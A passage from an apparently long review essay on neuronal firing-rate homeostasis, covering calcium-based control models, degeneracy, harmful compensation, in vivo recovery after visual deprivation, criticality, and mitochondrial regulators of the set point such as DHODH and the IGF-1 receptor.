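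The rule predicts that if the amount of one channel varies between neurons of the same type, the amounts of the others should vary in proportion. Measurements of messenger RNA in single crab neurons show such correlations. The model also predicts that the slope of each correlation equals the ratio of the rates at which the cell makes the two RNAs, but nobody had measured those rates in single neurons when O'Leary and colleagues wrote.

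The same mathematics suggests that one regulator must control all the channels. If sodium channels had a calcium target of 10 and potassium channels a target of 11, the cell could not meet both. With calcium at 10, the accumulated potassium error would grow by one unit every hour without end, a problem engineers call windup. *Dual separable feedback systems govern firing rate homeostasis* presents evidence from flies for a more complicated arrangement. Losing the potassium channel Shal triggers changes in gene expression specific to that loss, and the paper proposes that this response works alongside a separate response to activity. Feedback on a channel's own protein or RNA would not need a calcium target, so it could avoid the conflict between targets.

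The simplest version of the rule, in which all the speeds are positive, also conflicts with Desai's result. It raises every conductance when calcium is low, but the silenced cortical neurons gained sodium current and lost potassium current. O'Leary and colleagues suggest that neurons use one rule while growing and another once mature. They added a leak to a bursting model cell, and under the growth rule the interval between its bursts settled at 181 milliseconds instead of 123. After searching 38,400 combinations of speeds, they found one that kept the interval at 129 milliseconds, with three of the conductances changing in the opposite direction to the rest. That combination could maintain a mature cell but could not have built one from scratch.

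Their growth rule produced a stable three-phase rhythm in 99.6 per cent of 507 simulated networks of the crab's circuit, each with random starting conductances. When the researchers then silenced the pacemaker cells by adding a leak, 93.5 per cent of those networks recovered their rhythm. But they had chosen the speeds by hand and by searching for combinations that worked, so the simulations show that such a rule can build the circuit, but not how evolution or development would arrive at the rule.

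### Different mixes, similar firing

Biologists call it degeneracy when different structures do the same job. *Homeostatic regulation of neuronal function* gives an example in which three types of channel produce the same output in proportions of 20:20:60, 0:20:80 or 50:50:0. A neuron with the first mix could lose one type of channel and compensate with the others.

In a real example from the review, the sodium channel NaV1.7 opens near the spike threshold and normally helps start the spike, while NaV1.8 opens at higher voltages and contributes only after the spike has begun. When NaV1.7 is absent, the threshold rises into the range where NaV1.8 opens, so NaV1.8 can help start the spike.

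In 20 simulations of O'Leary's bursting neuron, conductances differed several-fold between cells that fired in nearly the same way. In Liu's model, a cell could recover its activity after a disturbance, and again when the disturbance ended, without returning to its original mix of conductances, because the mix depended on the cell's history. The mix therefore can't serve as a record of the neuron's set point, even if the neuron's activity is very stable.

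Degeneracy has limits because one type of channel usually affects several properties. A change in potassium channels that restores the average firing rate may also alter the length of each spike or the energy it uses. A cell that must keep all of these within range has fewer acceptable mixes of channels than one that regulates only its rate.

### When compensation does harm

Calcium is a proxy for activity, but a change in the neuron's channels can alter the relation between the two. Suppose each spike lets in one unit of calcium and the target is 5 units a second, so the neuron fires at 5 Hz. If it loses channels that carry half of the calcium, firing at 5 Hz brings in only 2.5 units a second. The neuron then becomes more excitable until it fires at 10 Hz, which restores calcium to its target but leaves the firing rate doubled.

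O'Leary and colleagues' simulated neurons can fail more severely. The researchers deleted one type of channel at a time and let the rule compensate.

| Normal firing | Deleted channel | Immediate effect | After compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts | Channel that opens at very negative voltages (Ih) | Silence | Bursts |
| Bursts | Slow calcium | Faster bursts in one cell, silence in another | Bursts in both |
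| Bursts | Transient calcium | Silence | Steady firing without bursts |
| Steady | Slow calcium | Slightly different rate | Rate corrected |
| Steady | Transient calcium | Faster firing | Silence |

Calcium returned to its target in every case. In the last case, the deletion alone made the neuron fire too fast, and the compensation then silenced it. A drug that blocked the compensation would have helped this neuron but harmed the first one.

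Gorur-Shandilya, Marder and O'Leary found a similar weakness when they simulated neuron growth in *Activity-dependent compensation of cell size is vulnerable to targeted deletion* (2020). Crustacean neurons grow several-fold between youth and adulthood while keeping similar firing patterns. In the simulations, calcium feedback could compensate for this growth without measuring the cell's size, but deleting particular channels could make the compensation fail.

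An experiment in living flies shows that a neuron's calcium and firing do not always change together. In *Ectopic sodium channel expression decreases excitability of Drosophila Kenyon cells*, Greenin-Whitehead, Rozenfeld and colleagues (2025) studied Kenyon cells, the neurons in which flies store memories of odours. They gave these cells NaChBac, a bacterial sodium channel that stays open much longer than a fly's own. Researchers commonly use NaChBac to make neurons more active, but in Kenyon cells it suppressed spikes and prevented the flies from learning to avoid an odour. The cells also had fewer of their own sodium channels at the site where spikes begin.

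When the researchers switched NaChBac on only in adult flies, the calcium response to odours in the cells' axons and dendrites was normal after four days, but spiking and learning had not recovered. If the cells were regulating calcium there, they restored it without regaining the function that depends on spikes. However, compensation may not be the main cause of the lost spikes. In the researchers' model, a small amount of NaChBac raises excitability and a large amount blocks spiking directly, although the model fitted the recordings best when the cell's own sodium conductance also fell.

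A neuron can return to its normal firing even while the circuit as a whole produces fewer spikes than normal. In mice, Kovacheva, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery of the full in vivo firing range*, used a toxin to kill about 60 per cent of the dopamine neurons on one side of the substantia nigra, a region that helps control movement. Three weeks later, the surviving neurons fired only 2 per cent of their spikes in bursts, compared with 31 per cent in control animals. After more than two months, they fired normally in anaesthetised mice.

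In slices of the same region, the surviving neurons fired at 2.7 Hz without input from other neurons, compared with 1.7 Hz in slices from control mice. Their potassium current through Kv4.3 channels was less than half its normal size. A drug that blocks these channels removed the difference in firing rate, so the smaller current probably caused the faster firing. Kovacheva and colleagues regard this as successful homeostasis with a new set point for the cell's own rhythm, and suggest that the faster firing partly makes up for the missing neurons.

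The surviving neurons fired at a normal rate in living mice, which complicates that suggestion. They averaged 7.5 Hz, compared with 6.9 Hz in controls, so if the recorded cells were typical, the 40 per cent of neurons that survived produced only about 43 per cent of the usual spikes. The mice no longer turned persistently to one side, but they still hardly used the affected forepaw when they reared up against a wall.

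Cells can also work against each other when each corrects its own activity. Bergmann, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conflicting adaptations in an inhibitory feedback circuit*, using Kenyon cells and a single large neuron called APL. Kenyon cells excite APL, which inhibits them in return. In an earlier experiment, the laboratory had overactivated APL, which then became less active. APL may have been correcting its own excess activity, or responding to the Kenyon cells, which it had made too quiet.

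Bergmann and colleagues tested these explanations by overactivating the Kenyon cells for 24 hours. This again made APL too active, and it became less responsive, as expected if it regulates its own activity. If it served to stabilise the Kenyon cells, it should have inhibited them more.

The Kenyon cells meanwhile reduced their own excitation. Suppose a Kenyon cell normally receives 10 units of excitation and 4 of inhibition, for a net drive of 6. If it cuts its excitation to 8 while APL's inhibition falls to 2, the net drive is still 6. The two changes also opposed each other in the flies, and the Kenyon cells' responses to odours did not consistently fall.

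## Do neurons in living animals return to a set point?

Cultured neurons have no sensory input and never sleep, so their recovery in a dish doesn't show that neurons in a living animal recover. In living rodents, researchers usually disturb activity by taking away vision and then record from the visual cortex. Many record from the monocular region, which gets visual input from only one eye, so the disturbance lasts as long as that eye stays closed.

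### Recovery after loss of vision

In 2013, Hengen, Turrigiano and colleagues reported the first observation of firing rate homeostasis in a living animal. They implanted electrodes in the visual cortex of young rats, closed one eye and recorded for several days while the animals moved freely. Average firing fell over the first two days, then returned to its earlier level over the next two to three days while the eye was still closed. Miniature currents, measured in slices of cortex, also changed in both directions as firing fell and recovered.

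In the same year, *Synaptic scaling and homeostatic plasticity in the mouse visual cortex in vivo* (Keck, Keller and colleagues, 2013) reported a similar recovery after retinal damage in mice. According to the review *Homeostatic role of heterosynaptic plasticity*, activity in the visual cortex was at about 60 per cent of its earlier level six hours after the damage, then rose gradually over 48 hours. Miniature currents grew, and so did dendritic spines that the researchers watched in the living animals. Synaptic scaling therefore accompanied the recovery, but the review notes that Keck's group did not think scaling alone could explain it.

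Both results concern averages, which can recover even if no individual neuron does.

### Following the same neurons for days

Hengen and colleagues tested this in 2016 by recording continuously from individual neurons before and after closing an eye. According to *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations* (Clopath, Bonhoeffer and colleagues, 2017), each neuron's average firing rate was stable before the eye closed, dropped soon afterwards, and then returned to its own earlier value. If one neuron had fired at 1 Hz and another at 8 Hz, each would have returned to about its own earlier rate rather than to a rate in between.

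The recovery happened mainly while the rats were awake and active, and sleep suppressed it. Torrado Pacheco and colleagues (2020) later found that firing rates above the set point came back down during periods dense with sleep. Recovery from both directions is better evidence for a set point than recovery from below alone, because a process that only raises firing might stop when it reaches its limit.

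Recovery was less uniform in adult mice. In *Subnetwork-Specific Homeostatic Plasticity in Mouse Visual Cortex In Vivo*, Barnes, Sammons and colleagues (2015) removed one eye from each mouse and used a fluorescent calcium indicator to observe the same neurons for 72 hours. Average activity fell and then recovered, but 48 per cent of the previously active excitatory neurons were silent at the end. The activity of inhibitory neurons did not recover.

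Each recording session lasted only 15 minutes, and 32 per cent of excitatory neurons in control mice also fell silent over the same period, so losing the eye explains about 16 percentage points of the 48 per cent figure. Barnes and colleagues counted a neuron as recovering if it showed any activity at 72 hours. These neurons' activity did rise again on average, but the count doesn't show how many regained their own earlier rate.

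The recording methods may also explain some of the difference from Hengen's result. An electrode can only follow a neuron that keeps firing, so neurons that go silent tend to drop out of the data. Calcium imaging can still follow silent neurons but measures firing less precisely.

### A steady average in a dish

The strongest evidence that neurons regulate the average firing rate of their population comes from cultures. In *Interplay between population firing stability and single neuron dynamics in hippocampal networks* (2015), Slomowitz, Styr and colleagues grew mouse neurons on electrode arrays and added baclofen, a drug that reduces transmitter release. Average firing fell to 1.2 per cent of its earlier level, then recovered to 57 per cent after one day and 103 per cent after two. When the researchers washed the drug out, firing rose to about three times its original level, so the drug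 had still been acting and the neurons had been compensating for it.

In the electrode recordings, only 11 per cent of individual neurons returned to a rate statistically indistinguishable from their earlier one. Calcium imaging gave a higher figure, 46 per cent. But even in cultures without the drug, only 23 per cent of neurons in the electrode recordings kept the same rate over two days. The rates in those cultures still had a correlation of 0.8 with the earlier rates, so the busier neurons mostly remained the busier ones. The test counted a neuron as changed even if its rate had changed only slightly.

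Slomowitz and colleagues also measured several other properties of the treated cultures, some of which returned to normal while others did not.

| Property | Before baclofen | Early effect | After two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average firing rate | 100% | 1.2% | 103% |
| Ratio of inhibition to excitation | 3.1 | 9.9 (at four hours) | 3.0 |
| Share of spikes in network-wide bursts | Normal | Raised | Normal |
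| Average miniature current | 24.7 pA | 27.7 pA (at four hours) | 30.8 pA |
| Transmitter release by bursts, relative to single spikes | 1.9 times | 1.2 times (at four hours) | No difference |

The last row shows a drawback of the recovery. Synapses that release more transmitter in response to a burst can distinguish it from the same number of separate spikes, but the treated synapses lost this ability as the network regained its average rate.

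Firing also failed to recover under a different drug, the AMPA receptor blocker CNQX. It fell to 52 per cent of baseline and was at 40 per cent two days later, even though synapses had begun to release more transmitter. Homeostatic plasticity can therefore occur without firing rate homeostasis.

Clopath and colleagues suggest that precise set points for individual cells may be a feature of intact, mature circuits. Zierenberg, Wilting and Priesemann (2018) point out in *Homeostatic plasticity and external input shape neural network dynamics* that cultured networks fire in strong bursts separated by near silence, while the cortex of a living animal is continuously active.

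### Variance and balance

The spread of firing rates across neurons also returned to normal in Slomowitz's cultures. A neuron might regulate how much its own rate varies over time, too. Suppose one neuron fires steadily at 5 Hz and another spends equal time at 0 and 10 Hz. Both average 5 Hz, but the average of the squared rate is 25 for the first and 50 for the second. A cell with one sensor that follows its rate and another that responds disproportionately to high rates could distinguish the two patterns.

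Miller and Cannon describe models in which two slow controllers of this kind keep both the mean and the variance of a neuron's firing near their targets. Because the controllers measure different things, they can avoid the windup that occurs when two controllers have different targets for the same quantity. The models show that a neuron could regulate its variance, but the fact that the spread across cells in a culture recovers is not evidence that it does.

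The balance between excitation and inhibition is another candidate for the set point, since it returned almost exactly to its earlier value in the cultures. *Preserved Excitatory-Inhibitory Balance of Cortical Synaptic Inputs following Deprived Eye Stimulation* (Iurilli, Olcese and Medini, 2013) provides some support from living animals, reporting that the balance was preserved in young rats after a long period with one eye closed.

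But the balance changes over shorter periods. Twenty-four hours after Barnes's mice lost an eye, before activity recovered, the balance had shifted toward excitation and neurons had fewer inhibitory synapses. The researchers found no synaptic scaling or change in intrinsic excitability in the same layer of cortex. Here the balance looks more like an effector, which changes so that firing can recover, than a set point.

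A neuron can have more than one balance between excitation and inhibition. In *Sensory experience inversely regulates feedforward and feedback excitation-inhibition ratio* (2018), Miska, Richter and colleagues closed one of each animal's eyes for two to three days. In the monocular cortex, the ratio shifted toward excitation in the pathway from the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye, and toward inhibition in local connections.

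### Criticality as a set point

Some researchers propose that the brain regulates how activity spreads through a network. In the simplest model, each spike causes an average of m further spikes. When m is below 1, a cascade that starts with one spike contains 1/(1 − m) spikes on average. That is 10 spikes if m is 0.9 and 100 if m is 0.99, and the average grows without limit as m approaches 1. Criticality is the boundary at m = 1, between activity that dies out and activity that can grow uncontrollably. Cascades at this boundary, called avalanches, have no typical size.

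A network near this boundary may process information better. Gautam, Hoang and colleagues (2015), in *Maximizing Sensory Dynamic Range by Tuning the Cortical State to Criticality*, recorded from the cortex of anaesthetised rats while stimulating their whiskers. The cortex gave distinct responses to the widest range of stimulus strengths when its activity was moderately correlated.

To test for criticality, researchers divide a recording into short time bins and count each unbroken run of bins with spikes as one avalanche. In a critical network, the probability of an avalanche of size S falls as S^−τ and the probability of one lasting for time T falls as T^−α. The average size of avalanches that last for time T grows as T^β. Random noise can also produce curves of this form, so researchers now check a relation between the three exponents:

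β = (α − 1)/(τ − 1)

In the simplest model, τ is 1.5 and α is 2, so β should be 2. WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019) quotes Hengen calling this relation the only true signature of criticality so far.

Ma and colleagues (2019) applied these methods to nine-day recordings from the visual cortex of freely moving rats. The network was close to criticality in both light and darkness. Closing one eye disrupted criticality, and firing rates fell more than a day later. Criticality returned within 48 hours, when firing rates were at their lowest and more than 30 hours before they recovered. In the researchers' models, changes at inhibitory synapses could explain the result.

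The different timing is good evidence that the brain did not restore criticality simply by restoring the firing rate. In the simple model, the two goals can also conflict. If outside input alone would make each neuron fire at h Hz, the network's average rate is h/(1 − m). With h at 0.5 Hz and m at 0.9, neurons fire at an average of 5 Hz. If h falls to 0.25 Hz, the network can restore 5 Hz only by raising m to 0.95, which is closer to criticality. A network that adjusted only m could not keep both its firing rate and its distance from criticality constant when its input changed.

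In *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?* (2025), Hengen and Woodrow Shew argue more broadly that development, plasticity and homeostasis all bring the brain toward criticality. They analysed 143 datasets published between 2003 and 2024 and concluded that a long dispute over whether brains are critical came from a simple methodological choice.

The width of the time bins can affect the result, an issue Middlebrooks (2025) raised in his interview *Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew explore criticality and cognition*. Suppose spikes occur at 0, 3 and 9 milliseconds. With 5-millisecond bins, they form one avalanche of three spikes. With 2-millisecond bins, empty bins separate the last spike from the others, so the same recording contains two avalanches.

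Even with better bins, the test might not identify criticality. The review *Toward a Unified Analysis of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* cites Destexhe and Touboul's objection that nobody has clearly shown the exponent relation to be necessary or sufficient for criticality in the brain. Simulated neurons that share a slowly varying hidden input can produce critical-looking avalanches over a wide range of settings, without fine tuning of the network. Whatever Ma's rats restored after losing vision in one eye might therefore have been a pattern of shared input rather than criticality.

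Critics also doubt that a living brain could stay at an exact mathematical point. Shew replied to Middlebrooks that thousands of parameters affect a real network, so a large range of combinations is critical. This gives a network more ways to reach criticality, but it still has to be tuned. If m is the number of a neuron's connections times their strength, then 100 connections of strength 0.01 and 200 of strength 0.005 both give the critical value, m = 1, but changing the strength alone moves either network away from it. Shew also replied, more convincingly, that the benefits of criticality fade gradually with distance from it, so a brain only has to stay close. Hengen compares this to body temperature, which no one expects to be exactly constant.

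Neural activity may not even stay close to criticality all the time. Quanta Magazine (2019) reported that neurons in freely moving mice spent most of their time away from one proposed critical point. Hengen told Middlebrooks that activity also moves away from criticality when a rat presses a lever thousands of times, then returns when the animal walks off. A regulated variable can depart from its set point in this way, but the hypothesis then needs to predict when that will happen.

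### How a regulated neuron can still carry a signal

*Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis* notes that a constant firing rate would carry no signal, but synaptic scaling is slow enough to steady the average rate without disrupting the faster fluctuations that carry information.

Suppose a visual neuron fires at 32 Hz when its preferred stimulus is present, which is a tenth of the time, and at 2 Hz otherwise, so its average rate is 5 Hz. If all its input weakens and both rates halve, the average falls to 2.5 Hz. Doubling the strength of every synapse restores the rates to 32 and 2 Hz. Throughout the correction, the neuron fires 16 times faster with the stimulus than without it, but once the rates are restored, they no longer reflect the weakening of the input.

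Which neurons fire together can also carry information. *Rapid and active stabilization of visual cortical firing rates across light-dark transitions* (2019) found that firing rates in the visual cortex of rodents were very stable when the lighting changed, and that correlations between neurons were more informative about visual input than individual rates.

In the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, the firing rates of individual neurons change as they come to represent particular places and events. But *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity* reports that average activity over minutes stays stable across environments and during sleep. These observations fit a set point for the population better than a fixed rate for every cell. The visual cortex may differ because its neurons have more lasting roles.

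### The cell or the network?

The average firing rate recovers precisely even though the rates of single neurons don't, and Slomowitz and colleagues argue that this implies rules that operate across the network. This doesn't follow from the precision alone. Suppose 100 neurons with equal rates each correct their own firing, but typically miss by 50 per cent in random directions. The errors mostly cancel, so the average typically misses by only 5 per cent.

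Hengen's 2016 result has the opposite weakness, because neurons could return to their own rates without measuring their own firing. Suppose three neurons fire at 1, 4 and 8 Hz, and losing vision halves their rates. A signal shared by the whole network could restore all three rates by doubling the strength of every neuron's input. This explanation works less well if the disturbance is uneven. If two neurons at 4 Hz fall to 2.4 and 1.6 Hz, the same doubling leaves them at 4.8 and 3.2 Hz, so an exact return by both would favour separate control of each neuron.

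Connections between neurons could also help individual neurons recover. Clopath and colleagues simulated a small network in which neurons that preferred similar stimuli formed strong connections. When they scrambled the incoming synapses of up to 75 per cent of the neurons in a group, input from the undisturbed neurons restored most of the original preferences. The model concerns preferences instead of firing rates, and the researchers call it speculative, but it shows that a cell can return to its earlier behaviour without storing a target of its own.

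Barnes's results suggest that real networks have some influence of this kind. Before the loss of the eye, the neurons that later recovered tended to be active with one another, and so did the neurons that later went silent. Both groups lost inhibitory synapses, so this loss alone can't explain which neurons recovered.

Other evidence shows that individual cells help determine their own firing rates. In *Rem2 stabilizes intrinsic excitability and spontaneous firing in visual circuits*, researchers deleted the gene for Rem2, a protein that affects excitability, from scattered neurons in the visual cortex of mice. In slices taken eight to nine days later, these neurons fired spontaneously at 0.52 Hz, compared with 0.154 Hz in controls. Their neighbours, most of which were unaltered, did not prevent this increase. The experiment doesn't show that neurons measure and correct deviations from a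 set point.

Some regulation may act on parts of a neuron rather than the whole cell. In *Deprivation-Induced Homeostatic Spine Scaling In Vivo Is Localized to Dendritic Branches*, Barnes, Franzoni and colleagues (2017) found that after sensory deprivation, spines grew larger only on branches that had recently lost other spines.

There is good evidence that activity in the visual cortex is regulated, and Hengen's recordings make it likely that this regulation restores the firing rates of many individual neurons. The evidence that neurons regulate themselves is weaker, because losing an eye disturbs the whole circuit at once. A more direct test would change the firing of one neuron in a living animal without disturbing its neighbours, then follow it for several days to see whether it returned to its earlier rate.

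## What determines where the set point lies?

Baclofen silenced Slomowitz's cultures almost completely, but within two days their average firing rate had returned to its old level. The recovery doesn't explain why the average was at that level. Something physical in the neuron has to determine the set point, which is just a given number in the equation for integral control.

### A test for a set-point regulator

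A drug can lower a neuron's firing rate without lowering its set point. Suppose a neuron with a set point of 5 Hz receives one of four drugs. Two days later, with that drug still present, an experimenter adds a second drug that would normally halve or double the firing rate.

| What the first drug does | Firing after two days | Response to a drug that halves firing | Response to a drug that doubles firing |
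|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the neuron's input | 5 Hz | Falls to 2.5 Hz, returns to 5 Hz | Rises to 10 Hz, returns to 5 Hz |
| Halves the input and disables correction | 2.5 Hz | Falls to 1.25 Hz and stays there | Rises to 5 Hz and stays there |
| Prevents firing above 2.5 Hz | 2.5 Hz | Any fall reverses, back to 2.5 Hz | Stays at 2.5 Hz |
| Lowers the set point to 2.5 Hz | 2.5 Hz | Falls to 1.25 Hz, returns to 2.5 Hz | Rises to 5 Hz, returns to 2.5 Hz |

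When a neuron's set point changes, its firing shifts to a new level and stays there without compensation, and the neuron corrects later disturbances in either direction by returning to that level. If a drug reduces firing, the reduction alone isn't enough to tell whether the drug lowered the set point or put a ceiling on the firing rate.

Boaz Styr and colleagues applied this test in *Mitochondrial Regulation of the Hippocampal Firing Rate Set Point and Seizure Susceptibility* (2019), which came from the same laboratory as Slomowitz's experiments.

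### An enzyme picked out by a metabolic model

The search began with epilepsy, in which neurons fire excessively and often have an abnormal metabolism. Styr's group entered existing measurements of gene activity in brain tissue from people with epilepsy and from two rat models of the disease into a computer model of human metabolism, to estimate the rate of each chemical reaction. An algorithm then deleted metabolic genes one at a time and ranked the deletions by how far each would shift the diseased pattern back toward a healthy one. The group also analysed the effects of a ketogenic diet, a high-fat diet used against seizures. Fourteen genes passed the selection in all four analyses, and the gene for the enzyme DHODH ranked among the highest.

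The ranking may reflect a consequence of seizures rather than their cause. In mice with a mutation that causes epilepsy, DHODH ranked in the top 10 per cent of reactions after seizures began, but only at 59 per cent before.

DHODH is in the inner membrane of mitochondria, which use oxygen to make most of a neuron's ATP. It carries out one step in making pyrimidines, building blocks of DNA and RNA. It passes the electrons removed in this step to the respiratory chain, the series of proteins that powers ATP production.

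The group blocked DHODH with teriflunomide, a drug for multiple sclerosis, in cultures of mouse hippocampal neurons. Average firing fell from 5.43 to 2.46 Hz and showed no sign of recovery over two days. Firing returned to its original level when the researchers removed the drug. Genetically reducing the neurons' production of DHODH also lowered firing, by about 34 per cent, and adding teriflunomide then made no significant difference, so the drug probably works through DHODH rather than another target.

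The neurons also did not compensate in the usual way. Two days of teriflunomide shrank their miniature currents from 25.4 to 18.7 pA, whereas baclofen had enlarged these currents over the same period in Slomowitz's cultures. Teriflunomide also lowered the maximum firing rate the neurons reached when the researchers injected current.

For the second part of the test, Styr and colleagues added baclofen to cultures that had already spent two days in teriflunomide. Firing fell further, then each culture returned over two days to its own lower level. They gave other cultures TBOA, which blocks the transporters that clear glutamate from synapses. Firing rose, then returned to the lower level within about a day.

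These results meet both criteria, at least for the network's average. Each electrode picked up several neurons, so the recordings don't show whether individual cells had new set points. The experiments also lasted no more than about four days, so the rate might still have drifted slowly back toward its original level.

### Living mice and seizures

Teriflunomide does not pass easily from the blood into the brain, so the researchers injected it into the brain's fluid-filled cavities. In seven freely behaving mice, the average firing rate of 92 hippocampal neurons fell from 2.9 to 1.2 Hz. An injection without the drug had no effect.

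The fall is about as large as the one in culture, but it is weaker evidence of a new set point. The recordings lasted hours, and cultures take about two days to compensate for baclofen, so baclofen might have produced a similar result over so short a period. The researchers also did not add a second disturbance.

Teriflunomide also protected mice against seizures. After three daily injections, 15 per cent of mice had full convulsions when given a seizure-inducing drug, compared with 57 per cent of untreated mice. Warming also triggers seizures in mice with a mutation that causes Dravet syndrome, a severe childhood epilepsy that resists most drugs. These seizures began at an average body temperature of 38.6°C in mice given teriflunomide and 37.1°C in untreated mice.

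Many drugs that quieten neurons reduce seizures, so this protection doesn't require a lower set point. A lower set point would be useful because neurons should not compensate for it, so the benefit should last. Testing this would take weeks of treatment rather than three days.

### Why it is not a fuel shortage

An energy shortage reduces a neuron's firing, and blocking a mitochondrial enzyme might be expected to cause one. *Metaboplasticity* (Öner and Denktaş, 2025) describes potassium channels that ATP normally keeps closed. When ATP runs low, these channels open and move the membrane potential away from the spike threshold. In a more severe shortage, the pumps that maintain the membrane potential fail.

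Teriflunomide did not cause such a shortage. ATP levels at synapses were unchanged after half an hour and after two days, although the same measurement showed a drop when the researchers interfered with the neurons' use of glucose. Oxygen use for making ATP was also normal. When the researchers blocked inhibition in treated cultures, firing rose 8.3-fold. Starting from 2.46 Hz, that would be about 20 Hz, nearly four times the original rate, so the neurons could fire much faster than they had been.

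A shortage of pyrimidines doesn't explain the effect either. Treated neurons had normal levels of uridine, the end product of the pathway, and adding more did not restore firing.

Teriflunomide did reduce the mitochondria's spare respiratory capacity, which is the difference between their normal and maximum rates of oxygen use. Suppose a neuron normally uses 100 units of oxygen and its maximum drops from 250 to 200. Its spare capacity falls from 150 to 100, but it still gets the 100 units it normally uses.

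Interfering with mitochondria more generally had a different result from teriflunomide. The drug Bam15 makes the inner mitochondrial membrane leak, so some of the energy from respiration is lost before it can produce ATP. A low dose lastingly lowered firing by about 42 per cent, but when the researchers then added baclofen, the cultures did not recover properly. Bam15 therefore resembles the drug in the table that disables correction. A lasting fall in firing is thus not enough to identify a set-point regulator, even when the drug acts on mitochondria.

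### From mitochondria to firing rate

The proposed explanation for teriflunomide's effect involves calcium, which mitochondria absorb from the surrounding cell. The drug lowered the resting calcium level inside mitochondria by about 60 per cent. During a short burst of spikes, however, mitochondrial calcium rose 42 per cent more than before. Calcium in the rest of the synaptic terminal rose less with each spike, probably because the mitochondria were absorbing more of it. This calcium triggers transmitter release, so a smaller rise weakens transmission. Spare respiratory capacity also depends on calcium, so the same disturbance may explain why it fell.

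This explains why firing falls, but not why it stays low. Baclofen also reduces transmitter release, but neurons compensate for it, so teriflunomide must also change either the target or the signal the neuron compares with it. Styr and colleagues leave open whether the drug affects the calcium sensor or the effectors.

A change in the signal would be enough to move the firing-rate set point. A neuron that loses half of its calcium entry per spike doubles its firing rate to reach its calcium target. Similarly, if the sensor responds to calcium entering mitochondria and each spike starts to deliver twice as much, the neuron reaches its target at half its old firing rate and will return to that new rate after later disturbances.

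The measured increase of 42 per cent would lower a rate of 5 Hz only to about 3.5 Hz, so it couldn't account for the whole effect. It was also measured in synaptic terminals, whereas a sensor for the neuron's overall firing is more likely to be in the cell body.

### A normal set point with faulty correction

In *IGF-1 receptor regulates upward firing rate homeostasis via the mitochondrial calcium uniporter*, Katsenelson, Shapira and colleagues (2022) studied mitochondria in the cell body. They deleted the receptor for insulin-like growth factor 1 (IGF-1), a protein involved in brain development and ageing, from cultured hippocampal neurons.

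The neurons fired at normal rates without the receptor. But after two days in baclofen, their firing had recovered only about 45 per cent, while control cultures had recovered fully. Miniature currents and intrinsic excitability increased in the controls but not in these neurons. Their terminals still released transmitter more readily, but this was not enough to restore firing fully. When TBOA made the neurons fire too much, they still returned to their normal rate.

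The researchers traced the fault to the mitochondrial calcium uniporter, the channel through which calcium enters mitochondria. In normal cell bodies, bursts of spikes sent calcium into the mitochondria but single spikes did not. Neurons without the IGF-1 receptor made less of two uniporter components and took up less calcium during bursts. When they made these neurons produce extra uniporter proteins, firing under baclofen recovered to 93 per cent of its earlier level, compared with 36 per cent in neurons given an inactive substitute. ATP levels were unchanged in neurons without the receptor, so an energy shortage doesn't explain this result either.

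Katsenelson and colleagues propose that the uniporter is a sensor for firing rate homeostasis. But with less calcium from each burst, the neurons' normal rate didn't change, and they still corrected excessive firing. The uniporter therefore doesn't behave like the sensor in a simple controller, which should have raised the normal rate.

The uniporter may instead trigger the response to low activity. In control cultures under baclofen, the share of spikes in bursts first fell, then rose above normal, and the researchers suggest that these bursts start the compensation. But only about a quarter of spikes were in bursts before treatment. If firing drops below a quarter of its normal rate, there are fewer burst spikes than before, even if every spike is in a burst. The trigger would then have to depend on the share of spikes in bursts rather than the number.

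Whatever the uniporter's exact role, the two studies are good evidence that neurons use at least partly separate machinery to determine the set point and to return activity to it. Blocking DHODH moves the set point, but neurons still correct deviations from it. Deleting the IGF-1 receptor impairs upward correction without moving the set point.

### A regulator outside the mitochondria

The same laboratory later found another way to move the set point. In *NMDA receptors regulate the firing rate set point of hippocampal circuits*, Ruggiero, Heim and colleagues (2025) continuously blocked NMDA receptors in cultures. Network firing fell to a new set point, and the cultures could still recover from disturbances. Excitatory synapses accounted for the lower set point, while the excitability of one class of inhibitory neuron kept the network stable.

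In behaving mice, a continuous block in the hippocampus also lowered the network's firing without triggering compensation, and individual neurons' activity kept drifting as much as before. A commentary, *What if what matters is emergent?* (2025), emphasises that the network's average is stable although its individual neurons are not. If so, the set point in these experiments may belong to the circuit, and a neuron's mitochondria would influence that set point without storing a target for the neuron itself.

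### A lasting change from before hatching

An experiment in flies suggests that mitochondria can also have a permanent effect on single neurons. In *Mitochondrial ROS and HIF-1α signaling mediate synaptic plasticity in the critical period*, Sobrido-Cameán, Coulson and colleagues (2025) studied the network that controls crawling in fly larvae. This network has a critical period of about two hours, late in embryonic development, when a disturbance can change it permanently.

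The researchers kept some embryos at 32°C and others at 25°C during this period, then raised them all at 25°C. Days later, the larvae that had been heated as embryos crawled more slowly, and their motor neurons fired fewer spikes in response to injected current.

Heat caused electrons in the mitochondria to flow backwards into Complex I, part of the respiratory chain. This produced reactive oxygen species (ROS), by-products of respiration that can act as signals. The ROS allowed HIF-1α, a protein that cells normally break down continuously, to accumulate and enter the nucleus, where it regulates genes.

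To test this sequence, the researchers gave motor neurons an enzyme that diverts electrons away from Complex I. Their excitability was later close to normal despite the heat. Extra HIF-1α in the motor neurons of unheated embryos reduced excitability just as heat did. Raising ROS or HIF-1α in the nervous system after the critical period did not slow the larvae's crawling.

To see whether the slow larvae were damaged, the researchers warmed them during the crawling test. The larvae sped up and could match normal larvae. After several hours in the warmth, each group returned to its earlier speed. This fits a lower set point, but the researchers measured crawling speed rather than firing rate, and they tested correction in only one direction. They describe the idea that mitochondrial metabolism encodes set points as speculation.

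The proposed link between this result and DHODH is that DHODH and Complex I both exchange electrons with the same carrier, coenzyme Q. But electrons flow backwards into Complex I when coenzyme Q is heavily loaded with them, and blocking DHODH should reduce that load. Since both interventions made neurons less excitable, they probably don't work through the same simple signal.

### Calcium regulator or energy budget?

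Mitochondria might influence the set point only because they absorb calcium, which neurons use to measure their own activity. In that case, any compartment that absorbed calcium in the same way would have the same effect, and the neuron's energy supply would be irrelevant. Alternatively, the set point could be part of how the cell regulates its metabolism, so that a neuron with less energy in reserve would have a lower one.

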